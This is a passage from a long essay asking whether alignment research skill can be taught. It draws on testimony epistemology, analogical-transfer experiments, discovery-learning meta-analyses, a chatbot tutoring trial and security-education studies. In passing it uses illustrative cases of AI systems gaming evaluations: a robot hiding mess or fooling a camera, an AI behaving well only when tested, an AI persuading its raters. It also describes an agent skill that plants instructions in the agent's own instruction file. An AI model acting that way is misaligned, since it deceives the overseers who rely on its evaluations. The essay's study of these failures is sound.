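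Malfatti's own model better explains why telling sometimes fails. She pictures a person's beliefs as a web and says the person understands an event when it fits into the web. An event may not fit because nothing in the web would have led the person to expect it, because it contradicts an existing belief, or because it has too few connections to the rest of the web. She borrows a story in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is an effect of curved space-time. Newton trusts the angel completely but lacks the concepts and mathematics to use this information, so it doesn't improve his understanding of gravity.

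Few people are in Newton's position when they hear about the robot and the sofa. Anyone who has seen a school drill its pupils for a test already knows that a score can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. The idea of an AI that behaves well only while someone is testing it may be harder to absorb, because some listeners believe that software does only what its programmers wrote. On Malfatti's model, these listeners have to revise that belief before they can absorb the new idea, and an explanation that leaves the belief in place may get their agreement but add little to their understanding. They would seem unable to absorb what they heard, but a teacher who found out about the old belief could address it.

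Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "transmit". In a later exchange, Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, notes that Malfatti rebuts the arguments against transmission without offering a positive argument for it, and that she relies on a liberal idea of transmission. Zagzebski could accept that the passengers on the platform came to understand the delay, but say that the announcement merely set off something they did themselves. Which description is right makes no practical difference to a teacher. Malfatti makes a similar point when she says that how testimony leads to understanding would be worth studying even if testimony turned out only to cause understanding, not transmit it.

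She also argues, in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), that speakers can produce understanding in others without having it themselves, provided they pass on a good theory or other representation of the subject. If so, someone who could not have written the list could still teach alignment.

### Teaching people to find things out

Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another, and sees no reason why a series of lectures could not transmit it. But he thinks the best teaching also does a separate job, which is to show students how to generate new knowledge. His example is the laboratory part of a chemistry course, where students do a few experiments to learn how to do experiments. If the purpose were to let them see each result for themselves, the course ought to include as many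 experiments as possible, and nobody designs courses that way.

Greco's distinction helps to separate the claims about alignment. Even if lectures can give students a thorough understanding of the known failure modes, the moderate claim might still be true, because original research also requires the ability to find new ones. To develop that ability, students would need something like the laboratory. Greco assumes that teachers can provide this too, since universities exist partly to turn students into practitioners. According to the strong claim, such training would not work for people who had to be told.

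Finding failure modes takes know-how, and philosophers disagree about whether telling can pass that on too. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give the example of a guitarist who explains a difficult riff to a friend. The friend may believe every word and still be unable to play it. Grimm replies with the example of a novice cook who follows spoken instructions and produces a passable chicken tikka masala, which he did not know how to make before.

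Searching for failure modes probably resembles both. Coral's exercise of listing the assumptions behind a system's safety and questioning each one is like a recipe, and a teacher can explain it in a few minutes. But the student still has to judge which of a hundred assumptions deserves a week's thought, and that seems more like playing the riff. A guitarist who needs a teacher and two years of practice can still learn to play well, though, and may later write new riffs.

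### Regenerating a deleted idea

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) himself proposed a test of understanding that people who have been taught can pass. The essay describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who thinks the bucket is magic can use it, but won't know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. If he sees a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes, it won't occur to him that the plant could do some of the counting. The inventor might think of this, because the inventor knows why the system works.

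Yudkowsky tells readers to ask of each idea they hold, "How would I regenerate the thought if it were deleted?" Once they have an answer, they should imagine also losing the knowledge it relies on and ask again, which makes the test harder each time.

He tries this on the Pythagorean theorem. He thinks he could prove it again if he lost only the proofs. If he lost the theorem as well, he is less sure he would notice there was anything to prove. He does expect he could calculate the longest side of a right triangle if someone gave him the two shorter sides, 3 and 4, and told him the answer could be calculated. Being told that it can be calculated is a large prompt. More than fourteen years before the list, Yudkowsky had already distinguished between solving a problem that someone else has pointed out and noticing the problem oneself.

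But in *Truly Part Of You*, he advises readers who got a thought from outside to "make sure it comes from inside as well". That advice would be pointless if people could never make what they are told their own. A student who learns about the robot and the sofa from a colleague can pass the test by working out the principle, imagining that she has forgotten the example, and then coming up with it or a similar one again. The 2007 standard is therefore weaker than the strong claim. He may have become more pessimistic by 2022, after his attempts to train a replacement had failed, but the 2007 essay gives no reason to think that hearing an idea first prevents a person from regenerating it later.

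One commenter had learned mathematics from algebra to calculus out of textbooks, with very little help from teachers, and had tried to understand every proof. They could solve the problems but felt sure that, with one or two accidental exceptions, they would not have come up with the proofs alone. Another commenter had wondered as a teenager how to calculate the distance covered by a steadily accelerating object, then forgotten the question. Years later he learned integration and recognized it as the answer. He doubted he could have invented calculus, but he had noticed that something was missing.

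People can understand solutions they could not have found, and they can notice problems without being able to solve them. Yudkowsky's claim is mostly about noticing problems. The teenager's experience suggests that this does not always take the talent needed to invent calculus, though the evidence is only the recollections of two people who enjoy mathematics enough to comment on such an essay.

Other comments show how hard the test is to apply honestly. A father who had forgotten most of his algebra worked out the quadratic formula for his daughter, but could not tell how much faint memories had guided him. Another reader doubted that anyone had ever invented the idea of mathematical proof from nothing, because Euclid built on looser arguments by earlier writers. Yudkowsky made a similar concession about his "null string".

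### The comparison with climate research

If people who had to be told about a field's main problems could not do original work on them, ordinary education would produce almost no researchers. A commenter on Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) makes this argument in an objection to *AGI Ruin* that Christiano had not listed. The commenter writes that Yudkowsky's view of who can make progress on alignment "seems insane". They could not think of any other field like this, and compared the view to expecting no progress on climate change from people who had not "independently discovered that climate change would be a problem".

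The comment is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim because it leads to an absurd result. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Suppose that people who had to learn a field's key problems from others cannot do original work on them.
2. Nearly all climate researchers learned from others that carbon dioxide warms the planet.
3. Nearly all climate researchers would then be incapable of original work, which is plainly false.
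4. The claim is therefore false of climate research, and anyone who holds it about alignment has to say what makes alignment different.

The facts support the commenter. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Syukuro Manabe, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2021 for modeling the climate, was born in 1931.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, because point 41 is about being able to write out the particular difficulties, not about having discovered for oneself that AI is dangerous. A closer parallel would be a climate student who knows that carbon dioxide warms the planet and has to work out alone that melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. Plenty of good climate scientists probably learned that from a textbook too, so the strong claim still fails. The moderate claim still stands, because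 a climate scientist who never noticed a problem missing from the textbook would not do much original work.

A defender of Yudkowsky might say that alignment is different because it lacks quick feedback. Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. He also expects some of the biggest questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. But he denies that researchers can learn nothing from experiments before the decisive attempt. For example, they can study small models of alignment failures, or try to understand a model's inner workings to a standard nobody can meet yet. He thinks that not being forced to solve alignment early makes the problem much harder for institutions but affects the science less.

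Climate researchers are in a somewhat similar position. They have only one planet, and they can't wait to see how the century turns out before giving advice. But they can test parts of their theories, as when modelers predicted the temporary cooling that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Alignment researchers have much less to test against, since no AI far more capable than people exists yet. This difference does not explain why the person who foresees a failure must have managed without a teacher. Slow feedback also makes it harder to trust people who worked things out alone, because nothing has checked their conclusions either. The defender can still hold the moderate claim, but slow feedback is no reason to prefer the self-taught.

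A defender could also reply that Yudkowsky means only a few people. Point 41 is about core alignment researchers, and a field can employ hundreds of people who run experiments and write software while a handful decide what the main problems are. This reading makes the claim much more plausible but less distinctive, since most fields depend heavily on a few unusually original people, who generally had teachers. The defender would have to add that alignment's leading researchers, unlike those in physics or biology, cannot come from people who learned the basics from someone else. Yudkowsky's only argument for this is his own failure to train such a researcher.

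If the claim covers only a few people, it also matters how they can be recognized. Christiano rejects the test in point 41. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching material, and that other researchers had no particular reason to write one. He says a report from his own organization, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in the list, and that only about half of the ten overlap with it. In one of the ten, an AI trained on human judgments that contain no errors may still learn to predict what a person would say rather than what is true, and so repeat human mistakes in situations the training did not cover.

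For the household robot, this means flawless ratings during training would not be enough. The newcomer could not make this sort of addition. Christiano is judging his own work here, but if he is even roughly right, Yudkowsky's list is a poor way to pick out the few. The report may well build on some basic problems learned from Yudkowsky, in which case it would be an example of people being told and then going further. The comparison with climate research can't settle how researchers came to know the failure modes, which is a historical question.

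A defender could also point out that climate science has textbooks, while alignment has no settled account of its central problems for a teacher to pass on. Someone has to work out the contents of a field before anybody can teach it, and Arrhenius did not learn his result from a course. This reply fits the early 2000s best, but it reduces the strong claim to a description of a young field, which should become less true as people write things down. Yudkowsky's list is a step toward a textbook. If the problem is the lack of a good textbook, the sensible response is to write one, which is nearly the opposite of what the strong claim implies.

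The explanations may have been part of the trouble. Christiano complained in 2022 that people had mostly not written down the arguments for Yudkowsky's position in a form that others could examine carefully. A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky recalled him often saying that he found his ideas hard to explain. The commenter sympathized, and accepted that many people had been very bad at understanding Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought that the arguments' lack of detail had become the bigger obstacle. Another reader objected that an expert's intuitions can be sound even when the expert can't put them into words. Both could be right, because an expert who knows something but can't explain it will find that listeners fail to absorb it, and may easily blame them.

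## Experiments on being told and on working things out

Yudkowsky's claim is partly about how people learn, and psychologists have tested several versions of that part in controlled experiments. The results that best support it come from experiments using a puzzle about a tumor.

In the puzzle, which the psychologist Karl Duncker made famous, a patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. A strong beam of rays would destroy the tumor, but also the healthy tissue in its path. A weak beam would harm neither. A good answer is to aim many weak beams from different directions so that only the tumor, where they meet, receives the full dose. Few people think of this unaided. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave 50 students the puzzle with no preparation, and only 4 found this answer.

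In another of their experiments, 27 students memorized three stories, one containing the same idea and two unrelated. In the first, a general wants to capture a fortress that many roads lead to. The roads are mined so that a small group can cross safely but an army would set off the explosives. He divides his army and sends a small group down each road, and they all reach the fortress at the same time. After a break of a few minutes, the students tried the tumor puzzle. Eleven of the 12 students who read that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't given this information. Questionnaire answers suggest that only one of those three had used the general's story.

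Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed to solve the puzzle. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person has but doesn't use unless something cues it. The effect is less extreme when students have no other stories to memorize. In that version, 43 percent solved the puzzle without a hint, and 76 percent had solved it by the end. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical figures at about 75 percent with a hint and 30 percent without. They estimate that only about 20 percent notice the connection for themselves, since about 10 percent of people solve the puzzle without hearing any story.

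These students resemble the newcomer with the household robot, who could repeat the objection about the sofa the next day and still not think of the photograph. The hint did not say which story mattered or how to apply it, so it could hardly have helped 11 out of 12 students if they had failed to absorb the story. They understood the general's plan but did not notice that it was relevant, much as someone who knows how to mail a letter can forget to mail it on the way home. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint and compared noticing the relevance to remembering to carry out an intention.

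A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that alignment requires noticing, since nobody will be there to give the hint. That is right, so the important question is whether teaching can get people to use what they know without a hint.

### Getting people to use what they know

Surface features, such as similar characters and settings, tend to remind people of past cases. An army looks little like a beam of rays, so the tumor puzzle doesn't remind people of the general. Holyoak and Koh paired the tumor puzzle with a more similar problem, repairing the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. They gave the lightbulb problem to 21 psychology students whose textbook had explained the tumor puzzle, three to seven days after a class discussion of the puzzle. Without any hint, 17 of them (81 percent) thought of using several weak lasers, compared with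 one of the 10 students who had used other textbooks. The researchers did not assign the textbooks at random, but the difference is very large.

A student who has heard about a robot that fools a camera may notice a robot that fools a microphone but miss an AI that gets good reviews by writing reports that please its readers, because the third case looks different even though the cause is the same.

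In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that stating the general principle alongside a single story didn't help students much. Neither did having them summarize the story or giving them a diagram of the principle. The colleague who could state the newcomer's mistake in a minute might likewise achieve little by stating it with one example.

Students did better when they compared two stories. In a later version of the experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989, *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*) had students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw their buckets of water at once. Of the 19 students who also wrote down how the stories were alike, 47 percent solved the tumor puzzle without a hint, compared with 16 percent of another 19 who read the same stories without comparing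 them.

This improvement disappeared in the next experiment, when the students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the puzzle. Without a hint, 11 percent of those who had compared the stories solved it, and 10 percent of those who hadn't. Catrambone and Holyoak then replaced the general instruction to compare with specific questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers arrived at the same time, and added a third example. A week later, in what looked like a separate experiment, 17 of 23 students solved the puzzle without a hint.

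Part of that success came from the puzzle's wording, which Catrambone and Holyoak had changed to mention rays reaching the tumor "all at once". In their previous experiment, 53 percent of students given the same kind of teaching succeeded with the new wording, compared with 18 percent with the old. The new wording was a small hint, and nobody rewords real problems to resemble the lesson. Still, only 10 percent of students who had the new wording but weaker teaching succeeded, so the better teaching mattered too.

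Professionals also benefit from comparing examples. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, taught 124 management consultants about contingent contracts, in which the terms depend on a future event that the two sides disagree about. For example, a seller who expects high sales and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a price that rises if sales are high. All the consultants read two examples, which half of them compared and the other half studied one at a time. Each consultant then negotiated with a partner in a role-play where a contingent contract would leave both sides better off. Of the pairs who had compared the examples, 59 percent agreed on such a contract, against 33 percent of the other pairs. Only 17 percent of the consultants who studied the examples separately connected them in their notes, although the two were on consecutive pages.

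The consultants who compared the examples were also better at recalling similar deals from their own careers, so the comparison helped them retrieve what they already knew. An experienced engineer who hears about two or three alignment failures side by side might likewise remember systems from earlier jobs that went wrong in the same way.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by an average of 0.50 standard deviations over other ways of teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average student ahead of about 69 percent of those taught in other ways. The benefit tended to be larger when teachers explained the principle after the comparison. It also tended to be larger when they tested students immediately, so some of it may wear off.

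People often explain an idea with one example and one principle, which is about the least effective kind of teaching in these experiments. Yudkowsky's listeners may have failed to generalize because of how they heard the examples, rather than because of any lasting trait. Someone who reads the 43 points in the List of Lethalities one at a time may miss how they relate, as the consultants missed the connection between two consecutive pages.

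### Trying before being told

The best-known evidence for the weak claim, that people understand better what they work out themselves, is the generation effect, which Slamecka and Graf described in 1978. People remember a word better if they produce it, for instance by filling in its missing letters, than if they read it. A later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, confirmed this.

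However, remembering a word is very different from understanding why a safety plan fails. In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) looked at studies in which learners had to generate rules, strategies or answers. These learners did slightly worse than learners taught in other ways, by 0.15 standard deviations.

Asking students to explain things to themselves works better. Chi and colleagues reported in 1994 that 14 students who explained a science text to themselves as they read it learned more than 10 who did not, by 0.94 standard deviations. The sample is tiny, but Alfieri and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.36 standard deviations across all the comparisons in which learners had to give explanations. Chi's students were explaining a text that someone else had written, so they did their own thinking after being told, like Burnyeat's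 schoolboy with his proof.

The closest match to the weak claim is a method that the learning researcher Manu Kapur calls productive failure. Students first attempt a problem they don't know how to solve, and then a teacher explains the solution. In published comparisons, students taught in this order did better on average than students who heard the explanation first, though some trials found no benefit. A teacher of alignment could use the method by describing a safety plan, giving the class an hour to look for ways it could fail, and then handing out a list of the known failures.

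This evidence supports the weak claim and, if anything, counts against the strong one. Most students in these experiments do not find the accepted solution and have to be told it, but they learn more from the explanation because they tried first.

Experiments with the tumor puzzle are less consistent. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the puzzle for ten minutes, memorize the general's story, and then return to the puzzle. Without a hint, 35 percent then solved it, compared with 41 percent of the 17 students who had started with the story. In Catrambone and Holyoak's last experiment, 12 students tried to solve the third example before reading its solution, and 10 of them later solved the tumor puzzle unprompted. So did 7 of the 11 who read the solution without trying first, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Christensen and Schunn (2005), however, found that people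 who had failed to solve a problem used a relevant clue they came across later, without being told it was relevant.

### Finding the answer compared with reading it

One of Gick and Holyoak's experiments bears closely on who can absorb an idea. They gave 45 students the general's problem without his solution, and 22 of them (49 percent) thought of dividing the army. All 45 then tried the tumor puzzle, with a hint to use their earlier answers. Of those who had divided the army, 41 percent thought of the converging beams, compared with 13 percent of the rest. Finding the first solution unaided therefore predicted finding the second, and may also have helped students find it.

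In a similar experiment, however, 47 students read the general's solution, and 76 percent of them then solved the tumor puzzle. The students in both experiments came from introductory psychology classes, so presumably about 49 percent of the second group could have found the general's solution alone. Even if all of those students solved the tumor puzzle, the remaining 27 percentage points must come from the 51 percent who would have needed to be told. On these assumptions, at least about half of the students who needed telling understood the idea well enough to apply it to a very different problem.

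The samples are small, and the test was easy because the students could look back at the story and knew they should try to use it. The students who found their own solution also had some disadvantages. Most had written down several plans for the general, and some had the small groups regroup near the fortress before attacking, which beams of rays can't do. A clear statement of a good solution, such as a textbook can give, may be more useful than one's own rough version of it.

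Being told did have a drawback, because the general's story steered students toward one kind of answer. Students who had read it proposed an average of 1.17 solutions to the tumor puzzle besides the converging beams, compared with 2.12 for students who had read no story. Much of that difference disappears if the converging beams are counted too, which brings the averages to about 1.9 and 2.2. But only 2 percent of the students who had read the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 percent of the others.

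This is some of the best evidence here that hearing an answer does harm. A newcomer who has just heard that a robot might hide mess behind the sofa may think of other hiding places and never consider that the robot could persuade its raters to score it generously. Gick and Holyoak did not test whether this narrowing lasts beyond the session. If it fades, or if hearing about several different kinds of failure prevents it, a teacher could avoid the harm without keeping the answers secret.

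### Learners left alone

Learners who work things out without a teacher usually do worse than those who are taught. Klahr and Nigam tested this in 2004 with children learning to design a fair experiment. To find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll farther, for example, a child has to change the slope and keep everything else the same. Of the 104 children in the comparison that Alfieri and colleagues used, half received direct instruction and half explored the materials by themselves. The taught children did better by 1.14 standard deviations, so about 87 percent of them did better than the average child in the other group.

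When Klahr and Nigam later asked the children to judge science-fair posters, a task neither group had practiced, those who had learned the method from a teacher did as well as the few who had discovered it alone. This contradicts a simple version of the strong claim, though the method is much easier than alignment and the children were judging experiments they were given.

Klahr argues that exploring worked so badly because nothing in the materials reveals a child's mistakes. A child who changes the slope and the ball at the same time still sees the ball roll. Alignment researchers face a similar lack of feedback, which Yudkowsky takes as a reason to rely on people who can foresee problems unaided. Klahr's experiments suggest that learners most need someone to point out their mistakes when they lack this feedback.

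Alfieri and colleagues found a similar result when they pooled 108 studies comparing learners who worked without guidance or feedback with learners who were taught explicitly. The unassisted learners did worse by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average unassisted learner at about the 35th percentile of the taught group. The disadvantage was larger for adolescents (0.53) than for adults (0.26). It was largest (0.63) when the other group studied worked examples, which are problems shown with full solutions.

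In a second set of 56 studies, learners had to find things out but received help, such as feedback, hints or requests to explain their reasoning. On average, they did 0.30 standard deviations better than learners taught in other ways. Guided discovery, where a teacher gives support or regular feedback throughout, did best at 0.50. However, assisted discovery had no clear advantage over worked examples, where learners carefully read a good solution instead of finding one.

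The direction of the main findings is fairly secure, but a teacher shouldn't rely on the exact averages. The studies covered everything from arithmetic to motor skills. Unassisted learners did worse by 0.67 in studies from leading journals and by 0.24 in studies from lesser ones, while unpublished studies found almost no difference. Assisted discovery helped on average, but in the five unpublished studies of it, learners did worse by 0.54.

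Researchers have argued for years about how to interpret such results. In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that teaching with little guidance fails because searching for a solution uses up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and leaves little capacity for learning. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that the criticized methods include a good deal of guidance, as did Schmidt and colleagues. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark answered by again recommending worked examples.

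By then the two sides disagreed about when to help students, and neither argued that students should manage alone. In a later exchange, Schwartz and colleagues imagined children who must learn to tie a shoelace without ever having seen a shoe, and thought the children should handle one first. Alfieri and colleagues suggested that someone should first explain to the children what tying it is for. A newcomer to alignment who has never seen an AI system misbehave is in a similar position, and might benefit both from an afternoon with a small model that cheats on its task and from an explanation of why the cheating matters.

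Research on university teaching supports the same conclusion. Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014) pooled 225 studies of undergraduate science, engineering and mathematics courses. Students in courses with active learning, where they do more than listen to a lecture, scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on examinations than students in traditional lectures. The active-learning courses still had teachers and textbooks, so the evidence favors making students think during lessons, which is a much smaller change than leaving them to learn without any teaching.

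### Answers from a chatbot

With an AI chatbot, a student can now be told the full answer to almost any exercise before attempting it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of how this affects learning, run at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023. While they practiced, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had no chatbot.

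KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test they took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more and did about as well on the test as those who had practiced alone. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

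The ordinary chatbot's effect supports the weak claim, since students who could get answers learned less than students who had to find them. But the students with hints also had help, and they did no worse on the test than students without a chatbot. The harm probably came from being able to skip the work, which is different from hearing an explanation after doing it. The trial also shows that practice results can be misleading. The students with hints solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without a chatbot, but did no better on the test. A student who asks a chatbot what could go wrong with a safety plan may likewise get an excellent list without getting better at writing one.

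GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but it would also give students less reason to check them, so it might not reduce the harm. FutureEd describes a more recent working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work they would learn from.

### Problems that nobody has posed

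In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the participants a problem. Even the students who got no hint about the general knew that there was a tumor to destroy and strong rays would burn the tissue around it. Unprompted generation would be more like hearing that a hospital plans to treat a tumor with strong rays and thinking to ask what the rays will do to the surrounding tissue.

Only about one person in five connects the general's story with a problem they are already working on. Looking at a plan that seems fine and recalling a failure from somewhere else is probably harder, so even fewer people may do it. This gives the moderate claim some support, because it suggests that knowing the standard failure modes does not by itself make a person good at finding new ones. It is much weaker evidence on whether a person could learn to find them, because most of the training lasted less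 than an hour. Gentner and colleagues note that experts are more likely than novices to use relevant knowledge they have, but experts have had more practice and have also been selected for ability, so either could explain the difference.

The participants were also ordinary students, schoolchildren and consultants, while Yudkowsky is concerned with a very small number of exceptional people. An average can hide the effect on them. As a purely hypothetical illustration, if the ability to find failure modes followed a bell curve and original research required a level three standard deviations above the mean, about 1 person in 740 would reach it. If better teaching raised everyone by 0.30 standard deviations, about 1 in 290 would, more than twice as many. A modest improvement in teaching could therefore matter a great deal for a rare skill. But the 0.30 that Alfieri and colleagues found is for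 learning particular lessons, and nobody knows whether teaching improves the ability to find new problems by a similar amount, or improves it at all for people near the top.

The puzzles are also easy to score, because the experimenters chose the solution in advance and can count how many students thought of the converging beams. To test the strong claim, they would have to follow people who first heard of the key failure modes from others and see whether those people later found any that nobody had listed. None of these experiments does that. Studies of software developers come somewhat closer, since developers work on real systems whose flaws nobody has listed for them, and they often don't think about security until asked.

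## Studies of teaching and practising security

Storing passwords as salted hashes, Coral's example of deep security, is standard practice, and a developer can look it up in minutes. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether people do it when nobody mentions security. In lab studies published in 2017 and 2018, they asked computer science students to write the code that registers users of a social network, and told only some of them to store the passwords securely. None of the others stored them securely. When asked why, they commonly answered that they would have done so for a real company.

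The researchers therefore hired 43 freelance developers online for a similar job and asked about half of them to store the passwords securely. Eighteen of the 43 first handed in code that saved the passwords as plain text, and 15 of those 18 had not been asked for security. The request did not always help. Eight freelancers ended up using Base64, which rewrites data in different characters and can be reversed by anyone without a key. In a later study, developers employed by German companies did better than the students and freelancers, but asking them for security still made a significant difference.

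These developers had two problems. The ones who chose Base64 didn't know how to protect a password. Others knew a reasonable method but used it only when asked, much as the students in the tumor experiments needed a hint to use the general's story. Some freelancers may have thought of security and decided that the client wasn't paying for it, which the experiment can't distinguish from not thinking of it at all. Either way, a one-sentence request was enough for many of them, so needing a prompt didn't mean they couldn't do the work.

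### What security professionals report

To find out what the security mindset consists of, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having one. Their paper in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* divides the mindset into three connected activities: monitoring for anything odd, investigating it to see whether it is a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters. Kohno's student was monitoring when she noticed how easily a car dealership had handed over her car. Investigating would have meant working out what else a thief would need, and evaluating would have meant considering whether any thief would bother.

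Monitoring is the closest of these to unprompted generation. A person can investigate or evaluate a flaw that someone else has pointed out, but monitoring requires them to notice the flaw themselves.

The researchers conclude that the mindset's three parts develop in different ways, and they don't classify it as simply innate or learned. Many interviewees traced their mindset to natural curiosity. Participants also described learning it through communities and mentors, according to *Article Review #1*, a student's summary of the paper. Both could easily be true of the same person, since a curious teenager is likely to look for other people who take things apart.

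Interviews like these are weak evidence on where the mindset comes from. People often don't know how they acquired a habit, and the researchers spoke only to those who have it, so the sample left out anyone who had the same mentors but never picked it up. The participants also mentioned harms, including strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. A course would probably avoid most of these if it taught students to look for flaws when asked rather than all the time.

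*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) uses measurements rather than recollections, though only of how well people evaluate flaws. People with different amounts of security training, including master's students with and without a security degree, rated how serious known software flaws were. Individual characteristics mattered more than formal education or professional experience. These characteristics included how well a person knew the system in question, which people learn, so the finding is weaker support than it may seem for the view that the security mindset is a matter of talent.

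### Courses in thinking like an attacker

Some courses try to teach monitoring directly, as Kohno's did with its security reviews. He later helped create the Security Cards, a pack that prompts engineers to consider who might attack a system and how. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* is a smaller exercise. Students read Schneier and then post at least two observations of their own, one before the midterm break and one after, for three points each. A sentence or two is enough, and "devious, strange, or funny" ideas are welcome.

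The Carleton exercise comes closer to unprompted generation than most because students choose which system to examine, though they know they must write a post by October 21. The assignment does not measure whether they still notice security problems in December.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) cites a 2024 review of American cybersecurity education that found little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods. One exception is a 2017 study by Hamman and colleagues, who taught cybersecurity students some basic game theory and reported that the students became better at anticipating an opponent's moves. The students knew they had an opponent, so this too was training in what to do after the prompt.

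The most detailed scores come from an assignment that Justin Cappos and Richard Weiss published in 2014. Each student writes a small program that controls who can read a file, overwrite it or add to the end of it. The program has to block everything forbidden and allow everything else, which is hard to get right. For example, a user who may overwrite but not add might try to write a passage that starts inside the file and runs past its end. The program should accept the part that falls within the existing file and refuse the rest. Students then receive all their classmates' programs and try to break them.

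Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015), in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, analyzed the results for a class of 75 at New York University. They ran each of 325 attacks against each of 61 working defenses. The weakest student attacker broke 23 percent of the defenses and the strongest broke 92 percent. Some of the most powerful attacks exploited an assumption rather than a particular bug. Many students had unknowingly assumed that only one file would ever be open, so an attack that opened several defeated a large number of defenses.

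Students who wrote good defenses usually wrote good attacks, but good attackers did not reliably write good defenses. This is some of the only quantitative evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction between ordinary paranoia and deep security, since it suggests that a person can be good at imagining attacks but unable to design something that resists them. General programming skill could also explain this pattern, because students who understood one basic point about where a program should store its information also made few simple mistakes elsewhere.

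Hooshangi and colleagues also found that the students who could break their own defenses had written poor ones. Students with sound defenses had nothing to break, so this finding is less damning than it looks. The researchers did not test the students before the assignment, so the scores don't measure how much they learned from it. They also left open whether building one defense helps students build a very different one.

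Some students can spot security weaknesses without having taken a security course. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, gave 15 undergraduates an hour to improve a simple adventure game while thinking aloud. The game gives players who stop a passcode to resume later. Thirteen of the 15 recognized at least one way to attack the game or a weakness in its code, although only two had taken a security-related course. One student typed the name of a later level, found that the game skipped to it, and concluded that it was "very easy to cheat".

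The instructions had warned them, however, that players would try to cheat and that other participants might try to break the code. Jensen and colleagues included the warning because they thought students might otherwise not consider security. Even so, nine of the 15 left security out when they restated the task in their own words, and two designed their solutions as if no one would attack the game. One of these two dismissed a possible problem because "there are no crazy people" who would cause it. Yudkowsky would probably call both happy innocents. The study can't show whether a course would change them.

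Most of the students' defenses were also fairly shallow. Eleven students disguised the contents of the passcode, for example by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A player who works out the disguise can write any passcode. Four students thought of checking that a passcode lists the items a player must have collected to reach the level it encodes. That check doesn't depend on the disguise staying secret, though it wouldn't catch a forger who knows the rules of the game.

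Wen and colleagues' own 2026 study shows that trained students can apply their knowledge very narrowly. They taught two cybersecurity classes to judge "skills", add-ons for AI agents that consist of written instructions and sometimes a short program. In all three examples, the program was harmless and the danger was in the instructions or settings. One skill told the agent to save homework reminders in the file it takes its instructions from, so a saved reminder could change how the agent behaved later. The students knew how to review code, and when they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe.

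The students in Wen and colleagues' study needed guidance to see that they were really deciding what to let the agent do. Only 11 of the 22 students enrolled in the two classes answered the surveys. Afterward, six of the 11 gave more specific answers about checking an agent's behavior, and all 11 said they could apply an audit to a skill, up from three. The second result reflects only the students' confidence. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the students could judge a skill they hadn't seen before, though they plan to.

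Work experience alone may not improve students' attitudes to security. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed computer science students for *I Don't Know Too Much About It* and found attitudes much like those earlier researchers had seen in professional developers, such as a tendency to trust other people's code because it is convenient.

### Two hours of training in New York

The best evidence that training helps people find flaws in a real system comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes teaching threat modeling to 25 of the agency's 67 employees in 2017. Threat modeling is a structured way of working out how a system could fail or be attacked. These employees averaged almost 15 years' experience in information technology and security, but none had used threat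 modeling before.

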